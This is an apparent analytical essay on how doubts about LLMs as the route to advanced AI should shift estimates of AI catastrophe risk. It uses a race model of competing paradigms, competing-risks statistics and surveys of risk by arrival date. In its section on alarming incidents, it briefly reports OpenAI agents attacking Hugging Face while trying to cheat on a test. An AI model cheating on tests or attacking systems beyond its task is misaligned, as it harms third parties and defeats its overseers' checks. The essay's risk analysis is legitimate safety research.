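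Byrnes believes there is a ceiling on what LLMs can learn from human text. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating what people wrote, which gets them a long way quickly but leaves it unclear how they would go further. Some readers of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that reinforcement learning might take LLMs past anything humans can do. This year's mathematical results favour their objection, at least where answers can be checked.

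Other readers argued about the architecture. Several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as it does but not much better. One reader inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might come from the whole approach. Either way, someone who gives up on the transformer has little reason to shift much probability to Mamba.

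Shared parts are one reason for the probabilities of related paradigms to rise or fall together. Alexander's account of how the field changes paradigm suggests a second reason, that the same companies would build them. He argues that new paradigms have been useful in the past because they let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning scale into results. LLMs still improve with scale, so the leading laboratories have no need to take a risk on anything else. If LLMs stop improving this way, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try out proposals they already have. One contributor to *Do confident short timelines make sense?* drew a similar lesson from o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, and concluded that the leading laboratories are not too committed to their methods to innovate when returns diminish. If this is right, much of the probability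 that LLMs lose should go to designs that a large laboratory could adopt quickly with its existing computers and staff.

Most of the best-funded work outside ordinary LLMs in 2026 is not very far from them. David Silver's company aims to do without human data, but it builds on research that used deep networks throughout. LeCun expects deep learning to remain, and OpenAI's search for a new architecture is closer still to ordinary LLMs. A flaw in deep learning would damage all three, but the first two would be largely unaffected if the flaw were only in imitating text.

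Money may be a poor guide to the prospects of the more distant candidates, though. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to get little attention or revenue until it does something that LLMs can't. Because LLMs can already do a great deal, most of the work would be done by then. The researchers he worries about experiment with toy models and publish their findings, which doesn't require a billion dollars.

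Byrnes argued in 2025 that a far more powerful paradigm could exist without anyone having found it yet, because an elegant idea can be hard to find. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had carried a million-dollar prize for years without anyone proving it. A proof arrived in November 2026, with the help of AI. This doesn't undermine his point about hidden ideas, but it weakens his prediction that LLMs will contribute to the next paradigm only as ordinary research tools do. One reader of his 2023 post had suggested that LLMs would stall only after helping to create a somewhat better successor, and that the process would then repeat. Many such small steps could lead to a paradigm very different from LLMs without anyone having to make a large leap.

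### How much credence there is to move

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked what further scaling would achieve once AIs match the best humans. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* at about the same time, he estimated a roughly 65% chance that LLMs would be the key paradigm if AGI arrives before 2035, counting full automation of AI research as good enough. He called this view poorly considered, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

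Greenblatt's 65% is conditional on AGI arriving before 2035, so it doesn't determine the probability of "none". Someone who accepts it and gives a 15% chance to no AGI before 2035 should put about 55% on LLMs (0.65 × 0.85) and 30% on all other paradigms together. The original credences in the example imply 71% for LLMs given arrival, slightly higher than Greenblatt's figure.

Greenblatt also gave about 10% to a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. His 35% for other paradigms has different conditions attached, so the two figures can't simply be subtracted, but together they suggest that he expects many of the alternatives to arrive gradually. He thought new technologies usually start out poor, and that this would hold for AI whatever the paradigm. So a person can doubt LLMs without expecting a sudden breakthrough, although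 Byrnes does both.

Greenblatt's figure for superintelligence was much lower. He guessed about a 30% chance that developers would reach it basically by scaling LLMs, and said he felt even more confused about that. So a person can be fairly confident that LLMs will be the first advanced AI while doubting that scaling them will lead to superintelligence. In the partition, this affects the conditional risk of LLMs, because that risk includes any catastrophe caused by a successor that LLMs helped to build before the horizon.

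People who already doubt LLMs have less probability to reassign. In September 2025, replying to Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis gave only about a 20% chance to LLMs scaling to a transformative technology. If further bad news about LLMs lowered that to 10%, it would free only ten percentage points, so total risk could not change much.

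The number of points that move also depends on how broadly "LLM" is defined. Greenblatt's definition includes a system that starts as an LLM and then learns by reinforcement to carry out tasks. A definition this broad makes the credence in LLMs larger and harder to reduce, because most objections apply to only part of it. Suppose the 60% on LLMs consists of 10 points for models that only predict text and 50 points for everything developers build on top of them. Proof that text prediction alone will never be enough would remove the 10 points. After proportional rescaling, LLMs as a whole would still have 56%, and total risk would rise only from 11.75% to 11.9%, even though the news might be reported as LLMs hitting a wall.

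Some people think that what LLMs lack could be added to them. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help to select actions), thought that the brain's cortex does roughly what a transformer does. On that view, the first AGI would be an LLM with extra parts, and most of the probability lost by LLMs alone would move to systems built on them. Byrnes has the opposite intuition about the cortex, but he was still nervous about ruling out the broad category of systems that resemble or include LLMs, because it contains many possibilities he had never thought of.

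A broad definition may group together systems that differ in risk. Suppose the text predictors in the example have a conditional risk of 5% and the other LLMs 11%, so the average for LLMs is still 10%. Ruling out the text predictors raises that average to 11%, and total risk comes to 12.5%. Jeffrey conditioning assumes that the conditional risk for LLMs stays fixed, but here it changes even though the news had nothing to do with safety. Someone who uses a broad definition should therefore check whether the news has changed the mix of systems it covers.

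### Learning that LLMs fail and stopping work on them

Governments and companies can also make LLMs less likely to come first by stopping work on them, and the credence then goes to different places than it does after evidence against LLMs. Evidence that LLMs don't work may also be evidence that AI is hard in general. A ban on LLMs is no evidence of that, but it frees thousands of researchers and a great many computers for work on other approaches.

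English grammar marks the difference. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example that if the government had not bailed out the banks, some of them would have gone bankrupt. Someone who accepts that can also think that if the government in fact did *not* bail them out, they must have been healthy enough to survive. We reach the first conclusion by imagining a change to the world and following its effects, and the second by taking the present state of the banks as given and asking what would explain it.

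Lewis introduced imaging, a procedure for the first sort of thought, in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). It starts with every possible way the world might be, each with its own probability. To suppose that LLMs do not come first, we move the probability of each world in which they do to the most similar world in which they don't. In a later version by Peter Gärdenfors, that probability can be split among several worlds. Imaging reassigns each excluded world's probability according to what would have happened there if LLMs had not come first, whereas conditioning pools the probability of all the excluded worlds and distributes it among the remaining worlds in proportion to their existing probabilities.

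Where the probability goes depends on beliefs about cause and effect that the four credences don't contain. Suppose a law stops LLMs completely and, for simplicity, the other 40 points stay where they are. Someone who thinks most of the field would slow down might move 15 of the 60 points on LLMs to reinforcement-learning agents, 5 to the catch-all and 40 to "none", which makes total risk 10.25%. Someone who thinks the researchers would turn to other methods and soon succeed might move 40 to the agents, 5 to the catch-all and 15 to "none", which makes it 16.5%. Starting from the same credences, someone who instead learns that LLMs fail and rescales the rest proportionally gets 14.4%.

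Byrnes's view of a pause is close to the second of these. When campaigners called in 2023 for a pause on training the largest models, he thought it would probably help if transformative AI was going to be an LLM, and would probably do harm if it was going to be something quite different. He argued that work on scale and work on algorithms compete for the same effort. If the scale of a 2023 model is already enough and better algorithms are still needed, a limit on scale pushes people towards developing those algorithms.

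Byrnes thought, without much confidence, that a pause would on balance speed up progress on algorithms. He argued that reaching the cutting edge would be cheaper, so a wider variety of researchers and companies could get there and compete on the quality of their algorithms, without the distraction of huge training runs. But he also noted that their AI coding assistants would be worse, the industry would have less profit to reinvest, and some algorithmic ideas may only show their worth in very large runs. One reader thought a pause would slow progress, because better assistants speed up every kind of research and the gains compound, whereas a pause might not add many people to the work on algorithms.

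The reader's side of this has become stronger. In 2023 Byrnes put LLM assistants in the same class as programming libraries and websites where programmers answer each other's questions, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that they are now more useful than that. If a halt to LLMs also stopped people from using existing models, it would now take a much more valuable tool away from those working on the alternatives. If it only stopped the training of new models, they would keep most of the help and gain the extra colleagues.

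The effect of a restriction also depends on whom it covers. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that public campaigns against AGI focus far too much on LLMs. Researchers looking for a replacement can agree with the campaigners that LLMs are bad, and many describe their own work as safety research on robustness or controllability. He thinks they are mostly sincere. A rule covering every large training run, in any paradigm, would shift more probability to "none" than a rule covering only LLMs, but not if Byrnes is right that the next paradigm needs only a gaming graphics card.

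Real events often combine evidence with intervention. Suppose a leading laboratory announces that it is giving up on LLMs. If Alexander is right that laboratories won't risk switching to a new paradigm while the old one still improves with scale, the decision is strong evidence that LLMs have stalled. If the laboratory is leaving because it has found something better, it will also move its staff and computers to that paradigm, which makes the paradigm more likely to come first than the evidence alone would suggest. A laboratory that has run out of money would lay off its researchers instead.

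## How much probability moves to later dates

When LLMs become less likely to be the route to advanced AI, the share of their lost probability that moves to "none" depends on whether another paradigm arrives before the horizon. The examples so far use an assumed share, but a model of how quickly each paradigm is approaching can provide an estimate.

### A race between paradigms

In the model, only the first paradigm to produce transformative AI counts. Each paradigm has a hazard rate, the chance per year that it produces transformative AI, given that none has done so yet. Suppose LLMs have a hazard rate of 8% a year and all other paradigms together ("the rest") have 2%. The conditional risk of catastrophe is 10% if LLMs come first and 25% if the rest do. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones. The hazard rates stay constant, and any catastrophe happens soon after transformative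 AI arrives.

Let H be the sum of the hazards, which is 10% a year. In each short stretch of time, the chance that nothing has arrived shrinks by the same fraction, so after T years it is e^(−HT), where e is about 2.718. For paradigm i to come first at some moment t, nothing can have arrived before t, which has a chance of e^(−Ht), and paradigm i must then arrive, at its own rate h_i. Adding up these chances from now until year T gives:

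chance that paradigm i comes first by year T = (h_i / H) × (1 − e^(−HT))

The first factor is paradigm i's share of the arrivals, which is 80% for LLMs. The second is the chance that anything arrives by year T. Over 25 years, there is a 73% chance that LLMs arrive first, an 18% chance that another paradigm does, and an 8% chance that nothing arrives. Total risk is 11.9%.

Now suppose LLMs turn out never to be good enough. Their hazard drops to zero and the other routes keep theirs, so the chance that one of the other routes arrives within 25 years rises by 21 points to 39%. Those 21 points are 29% of the 73 that LLMs lost. The other 71% moves to dates more than 25 years away, and total risk within 25 years falls to 9.8%. Over 100 years, the other routes gain 83% of what LLMs lost, and total risk rises from 13.0% to 21.6%.

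| Horizon | Total risk with LLMs in the race | Share of LLMs' probability that goes to the rest | Share that goes to "none" | Total risk without LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.2% | 11% | 89% | 4.5% |
| 25 years | 11.9% | 29% | 71% | 9.8% |
| 50 years | 12.9% | 55% | 45% | 15.8% |
| 100 years | 13.0% | 83% | 17% | 21.6% |

So the same news lowers near-term risk and raises long-term risk. With conditional risks of 10% and 25%, total risk stays the same if 60% of the moved probability goes to "none", and the share falls to that level at a horizon of about 35 years. Two people who accept every number in the example will still disagree about whether the news raises or lowers risk if one counts catastrophes up to 2050 and the other up to 2100. Risk given arrival rises from 13% to 25% in this model, whatever the horizon.

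Milder doubt has a similar but smaller effect. If LLMs only slow down, with a hazard of 4% instead of 8%, total risk falls from 11.9% to 11.7% over 25 years but rises from 13.0% to 15.0% over 100 years.

Proportional rescaling gives a very different answer. Removing the 73% on LLMs and scaling up the other two credences puts 69% on the rest within 25 years, and total risk *rises* to 17.3%. This method treats the person as having learned only that LLMs did not come first. That is evidence that the rival is fast, because it is true in every case where a fast rival beat LLMs. Learning that LLMs will never be good enough is not evidence about the rival's speed if the two paths are independent. Most doubts about LLMs are of this second kind, so proportional rescaling will tend to move too little probability to later dates.

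### What first arrivals cannot reveal

The example kept the hazard of the other paths at 2% after LLMs dropped out. This assumes the paths are independent, meaning that knowing when one would arrive doesn't help predict when another would, and that stopping one doesn't affect the others.

Statisticians who study causes of death met this assumption long ago. A person who dies of heart disease can't later die of cancer, so death records include only the cause that came first. Health officials may still want to know how long people would live if doctors could cure heart disease, which is the same kind of question as what happens if LLMs drop out as a route to advanced AI. Competing-risks statistics deals with such questions. Birnbaum (1979) set out its probability theory in *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks*, written for the US National Center for Health Statistics.

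Suppose we know exactly what share of people die of each cause at each age. We can then calculate each cause's death rate at each age among those still alive. *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that independent causes with those rates would produce exactly the same records, however strongly the real causes depend on one another. An independent model that fits the data perfectly is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

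Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error. In an example from Tsiatis, the probability that the first disease would kill an animal only after age s, and the second only after age t, is e^(−0.1s − 0.2t − 0.02st). The last term in the exponent makes the diseases dependent. If the first were the only disease, 37% of the animals would live past age 10. Someone who had perfect records of deaths from both diseases but assumed independence would calculate 14%.

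For the race between paradigms, this means that even knowing each paradigm's exact chance of coming first wouldn't settle what happens without LLMs. Over 25 years, the chance is 73% that LLMs come first, 18% that one of the rest does, and 8% that none arrives. At one extreme, the rest would have missed the 25-year horizon in every case where LLMs won. Removing LLMs then leaves the rest at 18% and lowers total risk from 11.9% to 4.6%. At the other extreme, the rest would always have arrived soon after LLMs, within the horizon. Removing LLMs then raises the rest to 92% and total risk to 22.9%. The first-arrival chances alone therefore don't determine whether total risk rises or falls.

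*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which researchers can recover the dependence between causes from other variables that affect those causes differently. Smoking, for example, might raise the risk of one disease more than another, so a researcher could compare people who smoke different amounts. Nobody can compare many histories of AI with different supplies of chips, because there is only one history and it isn't finished, so any view about dependence has to come from knowledge of how AI research works.

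### Why the paths to advanced AI depend on one another

The most obvious link between the routes is computing power. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company wouldn't have enough even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the company had already given up video generation and was betting on text models, which Brockman said would reach AGI. Other approaches have to compete with LLMs for chips while LLMs keep producing good results, but many chips would become available if those results stopped.

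One episode provides some evidence of how quickly chips can move to other work. In August 2026, OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Those other models also belonged to OpenAI, and nothing suggests that they were a new paradigm. The episode therefore shows that researchers quickly find another use for idle chips, but not that they would use them to look for a replacement for LLMs.

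Money and staff could move in the same way, though more slowly. In the example, a small shift would change the result. If removing LLMs raised the other routes' hazard from 2% to 2.6% a year, total risk over 25 years would stay at 11.9% instead of falling. If it doubled their hazard to 4%, total risk would rise to 15.8%.

How much the chips would help depends on what the successor needs. Scott Alexander takes the most optimistic view of its speed in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up. The large computers now exist, so a laboratory that believed in a new paradigm could train very large models with it soon after its invention. Byrnes expects a gaming graphics card to be enough, so he has less reason to think that spare data centres would bring the date forward. One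 reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that an inefficient early version would come first, on a huge cluster, and would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single card. On that view, the relevant date is when the inefficient version arrives, and extra chips bring it closer.

Other links delay both paths together. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would slow almost everyone, and a flaw in deep learning would hold back most reinforcement-learning agents along with LLMs. Investors who lost a fortune on LLMs might refuse to fund anything else called AI. Suppose LLMs failed alongside events like these, and the hazard of the other paths halved to 1% a year. Total risk over 25 years would then be 5.5%, well under the 9.8% expected if the paths were independent. Over 100 years it would be 15.8%, still higher than the original 13.0%.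 Long-term risk can therefore rise even when the paths are substantially dependent, but the fall in near-term risk can easily disappear.

### Language models that help to find their successor

LLMs might also shorten the search for whatever replaces them. They clearly speed up research on LLMs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a measure of the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

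OpenAI reports that the success rate of its agents working alone on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, but warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before (the range is 1.5 to 2.8 times). A change in task choice is less likely to explain this estimate, because it is based on the models' benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

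Finding a new paradigm, however, probably depends more on ideas than on the number of tasks completed. The evidence that AI contributes such ideas is weaker, although it has changed within a few months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes what OpenAI's researchers told the company about where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited the coding agent Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on later training and on safety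 monitoring still credited people with every central idea.

Agents also remain poor at planning experiments and judging which research is worth doing, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes. METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

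All of this work aims to improve LLMs, and LLMs that help improve a familiar design may not help discover an unfamiliar one. But much of the daily work, such as writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed, is the same in any paradigm. LLMs therefore very likely make some difference to people working on the alternatives.

Total risk depends partly on whether LLM tools keep helping the other routes after LLMs stall. Suppose the tools double the other routes' combined hazard from 2% to 4% a year. While LLMs have a hazard of 8% a year themselves, total risk over 25 years is 14.3%. If LLMs stall but people keep using them, the other routes stay at 4% and total risk rises to 15.8%. If a ban stops LLMs and also removes the tools, the other routes return to 2% and total risk falls to 9.8%. It also matters how capable LLMs are when they stall, since models just short of replacing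 human researchers would help those researchers far more than the models of 2023 did.

Byrnes doubts that LLMs will ever be autonomous researchers, but adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that he isn't sure he would care if they found the next paradigm by themselves. He considers the world before that discovery the lesser problem, and most safety researchers are already working on it. That may be a reasonable way for him to choose what to study, but the timing of the discovery still matters for estimating risk by a given date, because a discovery in 2030 leaves much more time for catastrophe before 2050 than one in 2045.

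### How long a successor might take

Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old and nothing as important has replaced it, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for the next advance of that size. Alexander gives a 25% chance that it comes within three years.

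Both numbers follow from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to be at any point in the wait between the two advances. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the second half of the wait, in which case the time left is no longer than the nine years that have passed. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, in which case the time left is at most a third of the time that has passed, or three years. In general, if a years have passed:

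chance that the wait ends within x more years = x / (a + x)

For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, *a* is 16, so the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of five years or less. The formula also leaves a 10% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer takes more than 81 years. Unlike the constant hazards in the race, the hazard for a transformer-sized advance falls as time passes without one, from about 11% a year now to under 6% after nine years.

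These waits are short enough to reverse the 25-year result. The formula gives a 74% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within 25 years, compared with 39% for the other routes in the original example. If that advance led straight to transformative AI, total risk over 25 years would be 16.5% with LLMs as a possible route and 18.4% without them.

A successor could matter as much as the transformer and still not be enough for advanced AI, in which case the world would have to wait for another advance. The estimated wait also depends on how large an advance is needed. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967. If AI needs something that fundamental, the median wait is another 59 years, equal to the time that has passed since then. The landmarks are also very unevenly spaced, with 43 years between the perceptron and modern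 deep learning but only seven between deep learning and the transformer.

Alexander considers the objection that easy discoveries come first, so later ones should take longer. He answers that fields also gain researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will soon join them, he treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait. His argument is plausible for an advance that many people are already looking for, but it relies on a general pattern, and a single missing idea could easily be an exception.

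Byrnes gives a wider range without a formula. In June 2025 he said the next paradigm would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, between 2030 and 2050, but that nobody really knows. To people who think this is too early, he points out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. That time included building huge data centres and training many experts, which he thinks the next paradigm won't have to wait for. He doubts it will arrive in under five years because the research he follows still has far to go, but he doesn't rule out that or a wait of more than 25 years.

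In the race, with LLMs at 8% a year and the same conditional risks, removing LLMs leaves the total risk over 25 years unchanged if the other routes have a hazard of 3% a year instead of 2%. At 3%, the other routes alone would have a 53% chance of producing advanced AI in that time. Someone who shares Byrnes's dates probably puts that chance higher, and should conclude that the failure of LLMs raises risk even over 25 years, provided that the alternatives are two and a half times as dangerous as LLMs.

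But a successor may be far off. Many people expect advanced AI soon mainly because of the progress of LLMs, so if LLMs fail, much of the evidence for that expectation is lost. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without agreeing on how the cortex learns. Even a good idea can take a long time to produce results. Researchers had described the core of backpropagation, the standard method of training deep networks, by 1970, but deep learning became dominant in computer vision only after 2012. These are reasons to give the other routes a low hazard, though not zero, since far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1970. The 2% annual hazard in the example is already fairly cautious, as it gives only an 18% chance of a successor within ten years.

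Byrnes partly agrees that the search could be long. He concedes that valuable technologies seldom appear many years after they become possible, but gives wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote.

A proof made with AI settled the problem in November 2026. The problem was 166 years old when he wrote about it, and Lindy's law would have given less than a 1% chance of a proof within the next year and a half. The rule failed because the search changed once AI became good enough at mathematics to contribute. Ideas can still stay hidden for a long time, but his example now suggests a shorter wait for a new paradigm.

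The same could happen to the search for a new AI paradigm, although a mathematical proof is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check each step. Researchers have to test a new learning algorithm in experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The proof is a reason to give more probability to the early part of Byrnes's range, but it would be a stronger reason if a new paradigm were as easy to check.

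## Whether later arrival lowers the risk

The race model assumed that each paradigm's conditional risk doesn't depend on when it arrives. But people might be better prepared for advanced AI in 2050 than in 2030. If so, doubt about LLMs lowers the estimated risk both because some arrivals move past the horizon and because the rest come later, when people are better prepared. The size of the second effect depends on how fast conditional risk falls as arrival gets later.

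### Forecasts of risk by date

In *Forecasting thread* (2022), Eli Lifland asked readers of an online forum how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, knew of no earlier survey that had linked risk to arrival dates. The table gives his own answer, which he called exploratory. The last column comes from a version of the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), as it stood in November 2025.

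| AGI arrives | Lifland's credence | Lifland's conditional risk | Contribution to his total | Metaculus' conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 15% (to 2100) |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** | |

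On Lifland's figures, delay lowers the risk only a little. Moving the 8 percentage points of probability on arrival between 2025 and 2030 to the period after 2060 lowers total risk by 8% × (60% − 45%), or 1.2 points. Moving all the probability to after 2060 would lower it by 5.45 points. If we count only risk up to 2060, moving the 8 points lowers the total by 4.8 points, but mostly because later arrivals no longer count.

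Lifland explained why the dates mattered so little to him by splitting his estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe, about 50%, into three parts. He assigned 10 percentage points to the possibility that making AI safe is fairly easy, in which case extra time hardly helps. He assigned another 20 to success through hard technical work, where he thought time mattered most. The last 20 were for technical work combined with strong coordination to slow AI down. He wasn't sure whether longer timelines would help or hurt there, because the companies leading the race by then might not care about safety.

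Lifland's credences in the dates are now out of date. The first period has passed, and in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that his team had come to see 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to automate human work. The conditional risks are more useful, and Metaculus' fall much faster than his. Combined with Lifland's credences, the Metaculus figures give a total risk of 22%, and moving the same 8 points lowers it by 2.8 percentage points. These figures also deserve some caution, because nobody could score a forecast of extinction if it came true.

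In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) used a simple model that started from a guess that a superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In the model, each further year of alignment research, which tries to give AI the goals its developers intend, would lower that risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Diminishing returns would slow this progress and a growing number of researchers would speed it up, but he guessed that the risk would still fall at a roughly steady rate.

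McAleese also considered the dangers that a safe superintelligence could have prevented in the meantime. Dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, about 1/300 of what a year of alignment research removes. Other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, add about 8% over the century, close to the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord gives for AI. These dangers matter when deciding whether to delay AI on purpose, though they fall outside a total of AI catastrophes alone.

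The rate at which risk falls can decide whether the failure of LLMs is good or bad news in the long run. Suppose that in the race model every paradigm's conditional risk shrinks by a fixed proportion g each year, so that an arrival in year t carries a risk of r_i × e^(−gt). Total risk by year T is then:

total risk = (Σ h_i r_i) / (H + g) × (1 − e^(−(H + g)T))

The table uses the earlier hazards (8% and 2% a year) and starting risks (10% and 25%) over a horizon of 100 years. Its last row uses a straight line like McAleese's.

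| How every conditional risk changes | Total risk with LLMs in the race | Total risk without LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 13.0% | 21.6% |
| Falls by 1% of its value a year | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| Falls by 3% of its value a year | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Falls by 5% of its value a year | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Falls in a straight line to zero over 50 years | 10.4% | 9.2% |

If risk falls by about 3% for each year that advanced AI is delayed, the benefit of delay cancels the greater danger of the alternatives. Lifland's risk estimates fall from 60% to 50% over a delay of a little over 20 years, which is less than 1% a year, so on his view the failure of LLMs would still raise long-term risk. Metaculus' estimates fall from 50% to 16% over the same period, or about 5% a year, so on those estimates the failure of LLMs would lower long-term risk.

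### What extra years would change

Later arrival gives safety researchers more time. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 forum post, cites 28% annual growth in the technical safety field. It adds that each result builds on earlier ones, which suggests that hiring more people later can't fully replace lost years.

But McAleese notes that safety experiments on the wrong architecture may be less relevant to the AI that eventually matters, though some research doesn't depend on architecture. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models safety progress as moderate before AGI exists, very fast for some weeks or months once researchers can probe the real system, still fast for about a year, and then slower again. If this is right, a year's pause after the system exists is worth far more than a year's delay a decade earlier. If LLMs failed, the result would be only the less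 valuable kind of delay, since the new system would arrive later but nobody would have to pause once they had it. Fifteen years of moderate progress could still add up to a lot, depending on how much of the work carries over to the new paradigm.

Institutions might also be stronger. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. If each improvement is hard to find, advanced AI takes longer to arrive and improves more slowly afterwards. Governments and companies then have more time to react and can use less advanced AI systems to help them. This argument is convincing if AI is late because everything about it is difficult. It is much less convincing if a single idea is missing, because progress could be slow for decades and then very fast once somebody finds that idea.

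A longer wait also leaves more time for alarming incidents that persuade people to take precautions. *Let AI safety catch up* (The Indian Express) mentions one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support tools for slowing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up. President Trump, however, said the dangers "won't happen" and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China.

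All these warnings came from LLMs that were improving quickly. If LLMs stall, there may be fewer new incidents, and people may conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Bostrom similarly argues that if nobody heeds calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who made them lose credibility, and later warnings are harder to take seriously.

Computing power would keep accumulating during the wait. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which cheap, powerful chips are already abundant when somebody finds out how to build superintelligence. The 2023 post suggests that early spending on AI may have helped by reducing this overhang, so that progress came in smaller steps. Its author tentatively agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman that early arrival with a slow takeoff is the safest combination. One reader preferred late arrival with a fast takeoff, arguing that a slow takeoff creates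 more economic pressure to release unsafe models.

The usual reply to the overhang argument is that companies are no longer holding back. The 2023 post makes this point itself, and concludes that takeoff had already begun and that it was time to slow down. This reply works for LLMs, since developers use new chips almost as soon as they can get them. It doesn't apply if LLMs fail, because their data centres would then be free for a new paradigm.

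Cheaper chips would also let more groups compete, including small ones that can't afford safety staff. China might be a stronger rival by then too. One contributor to Forethought's note puts China's chance of gaining a decisive lead at 10% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 30% if by 2035 and 50% if by 2045. Forethought thinks this would mainly make the future worse in cases where humans keep control, so it may not count toward the risk of catastrophe. A reader of the 2023 post thought the rivalry with China mattered less than the race among American companies, which were much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. That race makes early arrival dangerous too.

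Later leaders might also be less careful. The 2023 post said it was lucky that the dominant companies respected safety as much as they did. A reader replied that many safety-minded employees had already left OpenAI. Careful leaders also help less if they can't slow down, and *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company not to slow down alone.

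The arguments for delay are much stronger when people plan it. In December, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his organisation, the AI Futures Project, has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the world adopts something like this plan. His estimate applies only to a delay that includes the plan's regulation and mutual inspection. If AI is late only because LLMs failed, the world gets the extra years without those measures.

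Later arrival probably lowers the risk from any given paradigm, but an unplanned delay may lower it only slowly. That makes Lifland's gradual decline in risk more plausible here than Metaculus' steep one.

### Where effort does most good

The level of risk if AI arrives at a given time is different from how much good a person can do about it. Forethought calls the second quantity leverage, the expected impact of an effort if AI arrives at that time. For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk they can achieve multiplied by the value of the future that this protects.

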